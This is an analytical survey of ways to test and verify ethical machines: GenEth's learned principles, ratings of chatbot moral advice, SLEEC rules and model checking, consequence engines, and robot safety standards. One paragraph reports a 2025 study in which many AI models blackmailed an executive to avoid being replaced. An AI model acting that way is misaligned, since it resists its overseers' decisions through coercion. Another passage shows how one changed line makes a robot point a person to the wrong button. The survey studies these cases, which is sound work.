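GenEth starts with a rule that accepts every verdict and its opposite. For the harmful missed dose, considering harm alone, the rule requires a difference of at least −2, so it accepts both the correct verdict (2) and the reversed one (−2). The program then raises the minimum to −1, which excludes the reversed verdict and keeps the correct one. When raising the minimums would also exclude a correct verdict, the program adds an alternative clause to cover that case.

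The ethicist chose some of the duties and scales only after contradictions appeared. At first, the small and the considerable benefit had the same score, so two cases with identical numbers had opposite verdicts. The program detected the contradiction and prompted the ethicist to change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist widened the scale for benefit. The case of the patient who didn't respond led to another contradiction, which the ethicist resolved by adding the duty to maintain interaction.

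With all four cases entered, the principle is to notify the overseer if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the difference for harm is at least 1;
- the difference for interaction is at least 1;
- the difference for benefit is at least 3;
- the differences for harm, autonomy and interaction are all at least −1, and the difference for benefit is at least −3.

For the patient who refuses a slightly more comfortable evening, the differences for harm and interaction are 0 and the difference for benefit is only 2, so the first three conditions fail. The last condition also fails because the difference for autonomy is −2, so the robot leaves her alone.

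The principle handles the four cases correctly, but it has only one degree of harm. A missed tablet that will cause a headache and one that could cause a stroke both score 2, so the robot calls the nurse in both cases, however clearly the patient refuses. An ethicist could correct this by entering the headache as a new case with the opposite verdict, but only if someone thinks of that case. Anderson and Anderson accept that the program's answers in untested cases are provisional.

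To check the principles in *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medicine reminders, patients' decisions about treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88 per cent). One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85 per cent), and the one who disagreed most did so on seven questions.

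About 60 per cent of the questions came from cases the program had learned from. On these, the test mainly shows whether other ethicists share the verdicts that went into the program. Only about 11 questions were new. Most of the ethicists agreed with the program on all of them, but even a perfect record on 11 randomly chosen cases is compatible with an error rate of 24 per cent, since 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the ethical features. That might well raise the score, but the examiner would then be doing part of the machine's work by pointing out which features matter, and nobody will do that in a patient's home.

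In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), Anderson, Anderson and Vincent Berenz later used this approach to guide a simulated robot and a real one.

### Rating a chatbot's moral advice

GenEth can answer only questions that someone has already turned into scores. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can respond to almost any moral question in ordinary words, so researchers can compare their answers directly with people's.

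Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified moral Turing test in 2024. They showed a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4, without saying which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, so it passed the comparative version of the test. When they were then asked to identify the computer's answers, they did better than chance, possibly because those answers seemed too good, so GPT-4 failed the original version.

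In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his.

These studies show that people find the models' moral advice persuasive. They are weaker evidence that the advice is good, because people who need advice may not reliably recognise the right answer. Clear, sympathetic prose may also raise the ratings for thoughtfulness, whatever the advice. The participants rated only text and did not follow the advice, so the studies don't show how it would have turned out.

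### Competence behind the answers

Julia Haas and colleagues argued in 2026 that evaluators should look for moral competence as well as moral performance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes performance as producing morally acceptable answers, and competence as being able to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

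*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties in testing moral competence. Moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, so testing them one at a time can miss how a model combines them. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. It might defend a patient's right to refuse treatment in one answer and her doctor's authority in another, and an evaluator who asked only once could mistake either for its settled view.

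*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises most earlier tests for presenting ready-made scenarios that highlighted the moral features, scoring the verdict instead of the reasoning, and not checking whether a model noticed that it needed more information. Its own method examines whether a model identifies the morally relevant features, weighs them, connects them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises gaps in what it knows.

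Kilov and colleagues compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard ethical vignettes. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people on these. A care robot's work is more like the second experiment. A patient may mention halfway through a story about her grandson that she has been dizzy since breakfast, and the robot has to identify the dizziness as relevant.

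*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that recent papers have overstated the models' weakness, because open-ended questions do not draw out every analysis a model can give. It compared rubrics written by people and by leading models, each listing what a good moral analysis of a case should consider. The models' rubrics included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence that the models have much of the relevant knowledge. It is less reassuring about delegating decisions to them, since a robot that can list the right considerations when asked for a rubric may still overlook them during its evening round.

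Other proposals test the machine without comparing it with people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* would measure competence by structural conditions, before anyone decides which values the machine should have. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests one such condition, transitivity. If a model ranks autonomy above comfort and comfort above privacy, it should also rank autonomy above privacy. A robot that ranked privacy above autonomy instead could reach different decisions depending on the order in which it compared its options. A tester can check transitivity without knowing the right ranking, but passing is not enough, because a robot that always put the clinic's convenience above the patient's health could also pass.

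### From good answers to good decisions

Even if a language model gives excellent answers in all these tests, a clinic should not let it decide when to call the nurse until someone has shown that it would answer equally well if the questions were worded differently, and that it would act on its answers.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with people in a 2025 paper. In one experiment, with 474 participants, most of the models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however the researchers worded the question, while people did not. A model with this bias could answer "no" both when the clinic asks whether the robot should tell the nurse and when it asks whether the robot should keep quiet. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. A tester can check by asking each question in both forms and counting how often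 the decision changes, and would have to repeat this for every new version.

A model can also give the right answer and then act against it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, gave 16 models control of email accounts in fictional companies. In one scenario a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him, and some wrote beforehand in their reasoning that doing so was unethical. This shows that a questionnaire cannot replace a test of what the machine does, though the scenario was artificial and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so we can't infer how often this would happen in ordinary use. For the care robot, the tester would stage a refusal and record whether the robot calls the nurse.

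Disagreement among the judges limits how high any machine can score. In the GenEth test, the program gave the majority's answer to all 28 questions and scored 88 per cent, the highest score possible. The missing 12 per cent reflects disagreement among the ethicists, so no machine could have passed if a regulator had required 90 per cent.

The Andersons would avoid this problem by keeping machines out of decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. But the regulator would then have to say how much disagreement is too much. At least one ethicist dissented on 11 of the 28 questions, so a rule requiring unanimity would take 39 per cent of the questions away from the machine. A rule requiring only a majority would take away none. The ethicists disagreed most on the questions about changing a patient's mind, which are also the hardest ones for a care robot to avoid.

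### Checking the reasoning instead

Arnold and Scheutz would replace the moral Turing test with verification. Designers would build a robot that represents its norms explicitly and makes decisions in a way people can inspect. An examiner would then check that the robot's reasoning follows the norms and that its behaviour follows from the reasoning, rather than whether it behaves like a person.

Inspection has the clearest advantage in cases that nobody stages. An examiner who watched the care robot would miss that it treats a headache like a stroke unless her trials happened to include a headache. If she could read the GenEth principle and its scale for harm, she could see the problem before the robot entered anyone's home. She could also find out who was answerable for it, because GenEth links each clause to the cases behind it. Arnold and Scheutz are right that inspection is a better test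 than imitation for a machine whose moral reasoning takes this form.

Language models do not have explicit norms that software can check. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, and a model's explanation of a decision may not describe what produced it. Designers could refuse to delegate moral decisions to such models, or add a separate component that does have explicit, checkable norms.

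Verification also does not show whether the norms are right. A robot could follow a bad principle without error, so ethicists or the public would still have to judge the principle itself. A correct principle also needs correct facts. GenEth's principle uses scores for harm and benefit. In the four cases, those scores came from an ethicist who already knew what the missed dose would do. In a patient's bedroom, the robot would have to work them out from a prescription, a few words of conversation and the sensor on the pillbox lid.

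## Ethical norms written as rules that software can check

GenEth learns its explicit norms from judged cases. Other researchers ask people to write the rules directly, then use software to check them for mistakes. These researchers call them SLEEC rules because the underlying norms may be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural.

### From a principle to a rule

In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues published the method for drawing up such rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, make it part of a longer process that ends with verifying a robot's design. Their example is a wheeled robot with an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and calls for help if the person falls or a fire starts.

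The process starts with a list of what the robot can do, since a capability can raise a moral question or help to answer one. For example, a camera that detects falls also films visitors. A group that includes ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users then chooses the principles that matter, such as autonomy. No sensor detects autonomy, so the group needs a proxy for it that the robot can act on. One possible proxy is obtaining the person's assent, which the robot can do through speech recognition. Finally, the group writes a rule for how the robot must respond to the person's answer.

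A rule has a trigger and a response, and it may also have a time limit and exceptions. In this notation, a medicine rule for the care robot could look like this:

```
when DoseDue then RemindPatient within 10 minutes
    unless patientAsleep then RemindLater
    unless patientRefuses then RecordRefusal
```

Capitalized names refer to events, and the others refer to measures, which are facts the robot can look up. If several exceptions hold, the last one takes priority, so the robot will not save a reminder for later if a patient refused her tablet and then fell asleep.

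A tester can stage a refusal and check that the robot records it and stays quiet. But the exception applies no matter which drug the patient refused. The group could add a line such as "unless (patientRefuses and doseCritical) then CallNurse", but would then have to decide which drugs are critical enough to justify overriding the patient's wish. A nurse or lawyer who can't read program code can still read this line and object to it.

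### Conflicts, redundant rules and missing cases

People who write rules separately can easily produce two that no robot could obey together. After a smoke alarm, the cooking robot must call emergency support within two minutes. After a fall, it must call within four minutes if the person assents. Otherwise, it must not call for four minutes. Suppose the person falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 12:04.

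Software can find this conflict by model checking, an automatic search through every state of a formal model that checks whether a stated property always holds. A tool translates each rule into a small process whose steps are events and ticks of a clock. The model checker then runs two processes together through every possible order of events, looking for a point where one rule requires a step that the other forbids.

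The same search finds redundant rules. A rule is redundant if obeying some other rule always means obeying it too. Suppose one rule tells the care robot to call the nurse within 30 minutes of any missed dose, and another tells it to call within 60 minutes of a missed blood thinner. The second rule is redundant, so the group could safely delete it, but they should first ask its author whether "60" was a typo for "6".

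Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving the conflict over the smoke alarm by shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that the robot always has time to call after the ban ends and before the two minutes run out. But the robot then has to respect a refusal for only one minute, even when there is no smoke. Letting the smoke alarm override the ban would also remove the conflict, without shortening the ban when there is no smoke. Both repairs are consistent, so a checker would accept either, and people have to choose between them on moral grounds.

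A second tool examines the whole set of rules at once. Its users list things the robot must still be able to do, and it searches for a sequence of events that includes them without breaking any rule. For the cooking robot, no permitted sequence included a call on behalf of an unconscious person on the floor, because someone who can't answer does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limited the exception to responsive people, so the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone replies. The care robot's rule avoids this fault only because its exception requires the person to refuse, not just fail to assent.

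*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The tool found a conflict that arises when a patient withdraws part of her consent while the system is tracking her outdoors. One rule required the tracking to go ahead within 300 seconds, and another forbade it once the new consent applied. The tool printed both rules and the situation in which they clash, and left the decision to people. Silva Junior and colleagues propose treating safety and certification as fixed and allowing trade-offs over values such as autonomy and privacy. Their example makes that division doubtful, because they list data-protection regulations among the sources of the patient's right to consent.

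A robot can still break a consistent set of rules, so engineers also have to check its design against them. One design for the cooking robot mistakenly let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call comes after five minutes instead of the permitted four. The engineers can use that sequence to find the decision that caused the delay.

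### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Checking a robot's design beforehand is harder when its behaviour changes with use. Engineers can instead add a separate component that applies the rules while the robot runs. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built one for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet at a rehabilitation centre.

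The component has three parts. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that appear in the rules, such as whether the patient is exercising or the room is too warm. An enforcer evaluates the rules and produces obligations, such as alerting the nurse. An executor translates each obligation into tasks, which the robot carries out in place of whatever it had planned. If an unauthorised person asks for a patient's medical data, for example, the component makes the robot withhold the data and explain why. It does not inspect every planned action, so if no rule applies, the robot's plan goes ahead.

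De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules and interviewed four academic experts about them. The experts generally considered the rules correct and effective, but asked for clearer wording and several changes. One proposed adding a rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of being tired. The experts disagreed about whether withholding data without consent serves the patient's autonomy or merely obeys the law. All four worked in fields related to computer science and had published research on SLEEC rules. Nurses and patients might have raised different objections, for instance to a robot that urges a tired patient to carry on.

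To test the software, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out which obligation the rules imposed in each. The software produced the expected obligation every time. This is good evidence that it follows the rules as its designers interpret them, but not that their interpretation is right, because the expected answers came from the same interpretation.

In the code that De Sanctis and colleagues published, a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold as well. The rule for training sessions shows the effect. When the patient stops exercising, the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions:

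1. if she did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages her;
2. if it has already encouraged her, it asks her on a screen what she wants to do;
3. if the exercises have caused her a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse.

A patient who hurts herself but completes every repetition does not meet the first exception, so under this rule the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot does not treat a lack of motivation as an injury, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. Under the same logic, the medicine rule above would have the robot remind a patient who is awake even if she had refused, because she does not meet its first exception. Reversing the exceptions would not help, because the robot would then remind a sleeping patient who had not refused. Two systems can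 therefore behave differently under the same "unless", so a regulator who approves the wording must also approve how it is interpreted.

The component took 76.1 milliseconds on average to respond to a change in conditions, and 104 at most. Nobody would notice the average delay in a reminder, but a robot arm moving at one metre per second would travel almost eight centimetres in that time. The researchers also generated artificial rule sets and found that evaluation time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses. This matters little for rule sets of the size published so far. Evaluation took about 15 milliseconds at the size of the largest one in the comparison, which has 39 rules for a car.

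In most of these tests, software supplied the conditions instead of real sensors. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the training rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the correct obligations. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so the trial did not test whether a robot would meet a deadline such as "within 10 minutes".

### Simulating each action before choosing

Rules like these require someone to foresee the situation. A robot could instead predict how each of its possible actions would affect the people nearby, and would then need only a rule for comparing the results. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a component that does this, which they called a consequence engine (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014).

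In one example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each of the robot's possible actions, predicts where the robot and the person will end up, and scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
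| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

A short rule then filters the actions. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. In the table only "ahead and right" scores below 10 for the person, so the robot drives into her path, although a rule against collisions would have forbidden it.

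The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots, one of which carried the engine while others stood in for people. The "hole" was a marked square that only the robot with the engine could detect. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each over the next ten seconds. It relied on cameras around the arena to track all the robots and a laptop to run the simulations, and the researchers had programmed in the position of the hole.

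On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When one "human", played by another robot, headed for the hole, the first robot always drove across in time to make it turn away. The researchers then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole as the first. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) reports the results of 33 runs.

| "Humans" rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
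| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, the robot had enough time to save one of the two "humans". Videos showed that it set off towards one, detected the other and changed direction, and so reached neither. The engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. Each choice could be the best according to the latest scores even though the series saved nobody, so a tester who examined the decisions one at a time might find nothing wrong. The successes were partly due to luck, because small differences in when and where the robots started sometimes put one "human" in danger first.

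Winfield and colleagues chose not to program a rule for deciding whom to save, because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to rank people, but requiring the robot to finish a rescue it has begun doesn't involve ranking them. This requirement would probably have saved one "human" in most of the 14 failed runs.

### What the proof covers

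Trials can reveal a fault like this, but they can't show that no others remain. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore rebuilt the consequence engine as a program that a model checker could search completely. To keep the number of states finite, they had to simplify the world to a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. A robot and two "humans" moved on the grid, and at each step each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

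The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that no human ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. Dennis and colleagues proved a narrower property for each human. If the robot believes the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never come to believe they have fallen in. A "belief" here is a statement the program has stored as true.

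A second program calculated that the first human never fell, but the second fell with a probability of about 72 per cent. The proved property still held, because the robot had no safe path whenever the second human was in danger. Someone who heard only that researchers had proved the robot's behaviour ethical might expect the second human to fare much better. The robot's first move caused much of the trouble. It always went to the far corner to get closer to its goal, and the engine could not predict that this would leave the robot badly placed later.

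Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot collides with something. The checker covered all 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action, which makes 65,536 combinations for the four actions. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when every other action would have done so too.

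Such a proof is stronger than any test by sampling, and it could be valuable evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. But it holds only relative to the information the engine has. If the robot's camera misses a person in a dark coat, the engine has no information that she is in danger, and she may fall even though every theorem is true. The proof also depends on the scores people supplied. If the designers had scored a collision as worse than a fall, the engine would have let people fall rather than bump into them, and a proof that it follows its scores would still have succeeded.

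The program that the checker searched also differed from the one that drove the real robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the verification replaced the original numerical scoring with logical reasoning about how severe each outcome was and who suffered it. The proof therefore covers the design, and engineers would need further evidence that a working robot implements it.

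The verified engine would be of limited use to the care robot. Dennis and colleagues point out that it treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. They consider this too simple for robots in the home, where a person's privacy can conflict with the need to report a problem, such as a refused dose.

### One changed line

An engine that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will harm her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a human and had to choose between two buttons without being told which was correct. The other had that information and could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing. Its predictions assumed that the "human" would follow its advice.

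For each action the robot predicted where the human would finish, and scored the result by the distance *d* in metres from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

If the human ends up on the wrong button, *d* is 0 and the score is about 0.08. If she ends up a metre away from it, the score is almost 1. The helpful robot aimed to give the human a high score, so it pointed to the correct button whenever she headed for the wrong one and otherwise left her alone.

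The researchers then changed the single line of code that combines the scores.

| Version | What the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Corrected her when she headed for the wrong button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever she did |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed her to the wrong button when she headed for the right one |

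Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that governments need to regulate it. They considered making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server before it could operate, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. The aggressive version of their robot depends on the ability to predict what people will do, and a robot without ethical rules may also need that ability to work beside them, so the experiment does not show that ethical robots are especially dangerous. It does show that certifying a robot gives little assurance if someone can alter its software afterwards. A regulator who approved the helpful robot would have to check that the robot in the patient's home was still running the same code.

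### Distress, missing rules and undecidable programs

One of the nine rules for the rehabilitation robot allows it to bring a patient different food, still within her diet, if she is "particularly distressed". The software can apply the rule only after someone has defined distress in terms of sensors and thresholds. De Sanctis and colleagues set the threshold for a room that is "too warm" at 26 °C, but distress is much harder to define. If the designers chose a heart rate above 110 beats a minute, the robot would count a patient who had just climbed the stairs as distressed and miss one who was crying quietly. The threshold is part of the norm, because raising it to 130 would deny the exception to some patients even though the wording of the rule stayed the same.

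Timing poses a similar difficulty because, as Calinescu and colleagues note, a robot updates its sensor readings many times a second, while consent can last for days or weeks. In the medicine rule, someone must decide whether "patientRefuses" is still true the next morning. If it expires too soon, the robot will nag the patient, and if it never expires, a single refusal could end her reminders permanently.

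No checker can show that a set of rules covers everything that matters. Software can confirm that the rules prevent every harm on a list, but people have to write the list. De Sanctis and colleagues treat a robot's behaviour as respecting ethics when it triggers none of the robot's rules, and state that this assumes a complete set of rules. Without that assumption, the software would not distinguish a situation nobody thought of from one that raises no ethical concern. Calinescu and colleagues want formal criteria for when a group may stop adding rules and exceptions, but these do not yet exist. Without them, a group that has stopped finding new cases may only have failed to think of more.

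Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) claim a more fundamental limit in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They argue that a machine sometimes cannot identify the right choice even when it has all the relevant information. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers control software for a railway switch. A robot that can read all the code must release her if the software is harmless, and detain her if some input would make it send a train towards workers on the track.

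The argument rests on Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a program H could always do this correctly, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs for ever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong about D, so a program that always answers correctly cannot exist.

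The engineer could take any program and add an instruction at the end that sends the train towards the workers. The switch will carry out that instruction only if the program before it stops, so the robot would have to know whether it ever does. No method can answer that for every program, so the robot will sometimes give the wrong answer or none at all. Englert and colleagues prove that this remains true even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly.

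The proof is sound, but its assumptions are far from a regulator's situation. It requires the robot to judge every possible program on every possible input without error. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the impossible cases might be rare and artificial. Engineers can also avoid them by designing software that a checker can handle, as Dennis and colleagues did when they kept their grid finite. The search is then logically possible but may still take too long, since a controller with just one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

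A regulator can also refuse any software that its maker has not proved safe. The robot in the thought experiment lacks this option because it does wrong if it detains an innocent engineer. Some harmless programs will fail, but their makers can rewrite them in a form that is easier to verify. Englert and colleagues similarly recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

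## Stop functions in collaborative robots

Stop functions bring a machine to a defined halted state, on command or automatically. If a system smaller and simpler than a robot arm's planning software can use them to halt the arm before it hurts anyone, nobody has to prove that all of the planning software is safe. Engineers have refined these functions for decades, so the criterion that a robot must not injure the person beside it now has unusually detailed requirements and tests.

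### What the 2025 standard changed

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. A new edition appeared in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the working installation, including the gripper, the workpieces and the program, and applies mainly to the integrator, the company that assembles the installation.

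The committee stopped using the term "collaborative robot". A collaborative application is a use of an industrial robot in which people and the moving robot share a workspace. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), Part 1, explains that collaboration depends on the application and not on the robot alone, so engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. The change is sensible. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, warns that even robots that carry only three kilograms and look harmless can have very dangerous uses. Replacing a robot's padded gripper with a screwdriver, for example, creates a new application even though the robot is the same.

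The new edition also absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people. It keeps three methods of collaboration. In hand-guided control, the worker leads the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the arm slows down or stops as she approaches. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch her, but not hard enough to injure her. The 2016 specification had a fourth method, in which the arm stood still while she was in the shared space. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, note that the new edition no longer counts this as a collaborative capability.

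The previous edition generally required safety functions to meet a single demanding level of reliability. Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot installation and gives each a default level, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standards committee. A designer may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The article calls the annex containing the list informative, but the contents page of BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, marks it as normative, so anyone who claims to comply with the standard must follow it.

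Part 1 divides robots into two classes. In a Class I robot, the moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms, the tool moves no faster than 250 millimetres a second, and the arm can press with no more than 50 newtons. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these limits, so a stronger arm that software holds to 50 newtons belongs to Class II, as do most industrial robots.

The standard does not cover the care robot, because Part 2 excludes healthcare and household uses and assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. The standard has had legal weight in the European Union for the workbench arm since 7 September 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added both parts to the list of standards that support the current machinery directive.

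### Reasons for stopping and ways to stop

A worker uses a normal stop at the end of her shift. It should halt the arm without dropping the load. According to IBF Solutions, having a normal stop should also discourage people from using the emergency button for routine stops. A protective stop usually happens automatically, when a safety device such as a laser scanner detects someone too close to the arm. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button when something has gone wrong. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Without that independence, one fault could disable both.

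The emergency stop has a lower default reliability than the protective stop because it is a backup for when other safeguards have failed or nobody foresaw the danger. A worker whose sleeve has caught in the gripper may not be able to reach the button, so the designer should not rely on it as the main protection.

These names describe why the arm stops. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories for how it stops, based on what happens to the power.

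| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts it immediately | Mechanical brakes halt the arm, which may leave its planned path |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm down, then the control system cuts the power | The arm stops under control, and the brakes hold it |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm down and keep their power | The motors hold the arm still, ready to continue |

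An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A protective stop can be category 2 if a safety function monitors the stationary arm and cuts the power if it moves. This suits a workbench, because the arm can resume as soon as the worker has taken the part. Category 0 does not always give the shortest stop, since motors can sometimes slow an arm more quickly than its brakes can.

### From the scanner to the brake

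If the worker steps towards the moving arm and a laser scanner near the floor detects her leg, several devices must work one after another.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The scanner detects her leg | A crate hides it, or dirt covers the lens |
| Signal | The scanner's "clear" signal ends | A short circuit keeps the signal on |
| Logic | The safety controller orders a stop | An engineer has entered the wrong distance |
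| Power | The drive slows the motors and a relay disconnects them | The relay's contacts have welded together |
| Brake | Springs press the brakes shut | Worn or oily linings slip |

With an emergency stop, the button replaces the scanner in the first step. The worker may not reach it, or its contacts may stick.

Engineers design the chain so that the most likely faults will stop the arm. The scanner sends its signal for as long as the area is clear, so a cut cable stops the arm just as a leg in the area would. The brakes need power to stay open, so they close if they lose it. These faults interrupt production but don't endanger the worker. A welded relay is more dangerous because the arm works normally until somebody needs it to stop. The safety controller can find such faults beforehand by testing the relay every time the arm starts.

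A test of one device can miss a fault in how the factory uses it. Microsoft requires a pressure-sensitive safety mat to detect a 30-kilogram weight on a disc 80 millimetres across. Even if the mat passes that test every morning, it will not stop the arm for a worker who steps over it. OSHA points out that faulty sensors also endanger the people who have to go in and replace them.

### Performance levels and redundancy

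A performance level grades the reliability of a safety function from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level covers a range of hourly probabilities of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to work when needed. The last column of the table applies these ranges to 1,000 arms that each work 2,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures per year among 1,000 arms |
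|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 6 to 20 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.2 |

The default performance level is c for an emergency stop and d for a protective stop. Most dangerous failures injure nobody, because an injury also requires a person to be in the arm's way before the fault is found. Engineers calculate the rates of dangerous failure from the circuit's design and component data, since trials alone would take far too long.

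Designers often reach level d through redundancy, with two separate channels that can each stop the arm. If a relay welds shut in one channel, the other still cuts the power. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and technicians check them only at the end of the year. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail in the same year about once in a million years of operation. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, such as coolant leaking into a shared cabinet, the chance rises to about 50 in a million, so the second channel adds much less safety than it would if all failures were independent.

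The 2011 edition required level d and a design in which no single fault could disable the safety function, usually one with two channels. Ferraro and colleagues explain that the new edition also accepts a single channel with automatic testing, provided the rate of dangerous failures is below 0.443 per million hours. This gives designers more freedom but makes inspection harder. An inspector can check for redundancy by disconnecting one channel and seeing whether the arm still stops, but she has to rely largely on the manufacturer's calculation for a failure rate.

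The least reliable device limits the whole stop function. If the scanner, controller and drive have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours, the total is 0.6, which is within level d. If the integrator uses a drive with a rate of 5 instead, the total rises to 5.3 and the stop function falls to level b.

The safety functions built into Class I robots need only reach level b. This lower level seems reasonable for a weak arm with a soft gripper, since a failed stop would be unlikely to hurt anyone badly. It is much less reasonable once an integrator adds a blade. Ferraro and colleagues warn that the integrator may then have to improve the robot's components and diagnostics or add a separate safety function outside the robot. They also criticise the standard for not specifying which Class I robots are suitable for dangerous applications.

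### How close the worker may come

Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must have stopped by the time the worker could reach it. She keeps walking while the system reacts and the arm brakes, and the arm keeps moving too. The minimum separation is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h is the worker's speed and v_r the robot's, T_r is the system's reaction time and T_s the arm's stopping time. B is the arm's braking distance. C allows for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the worker and the arm.

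| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's movement during reaction and stopping | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 |
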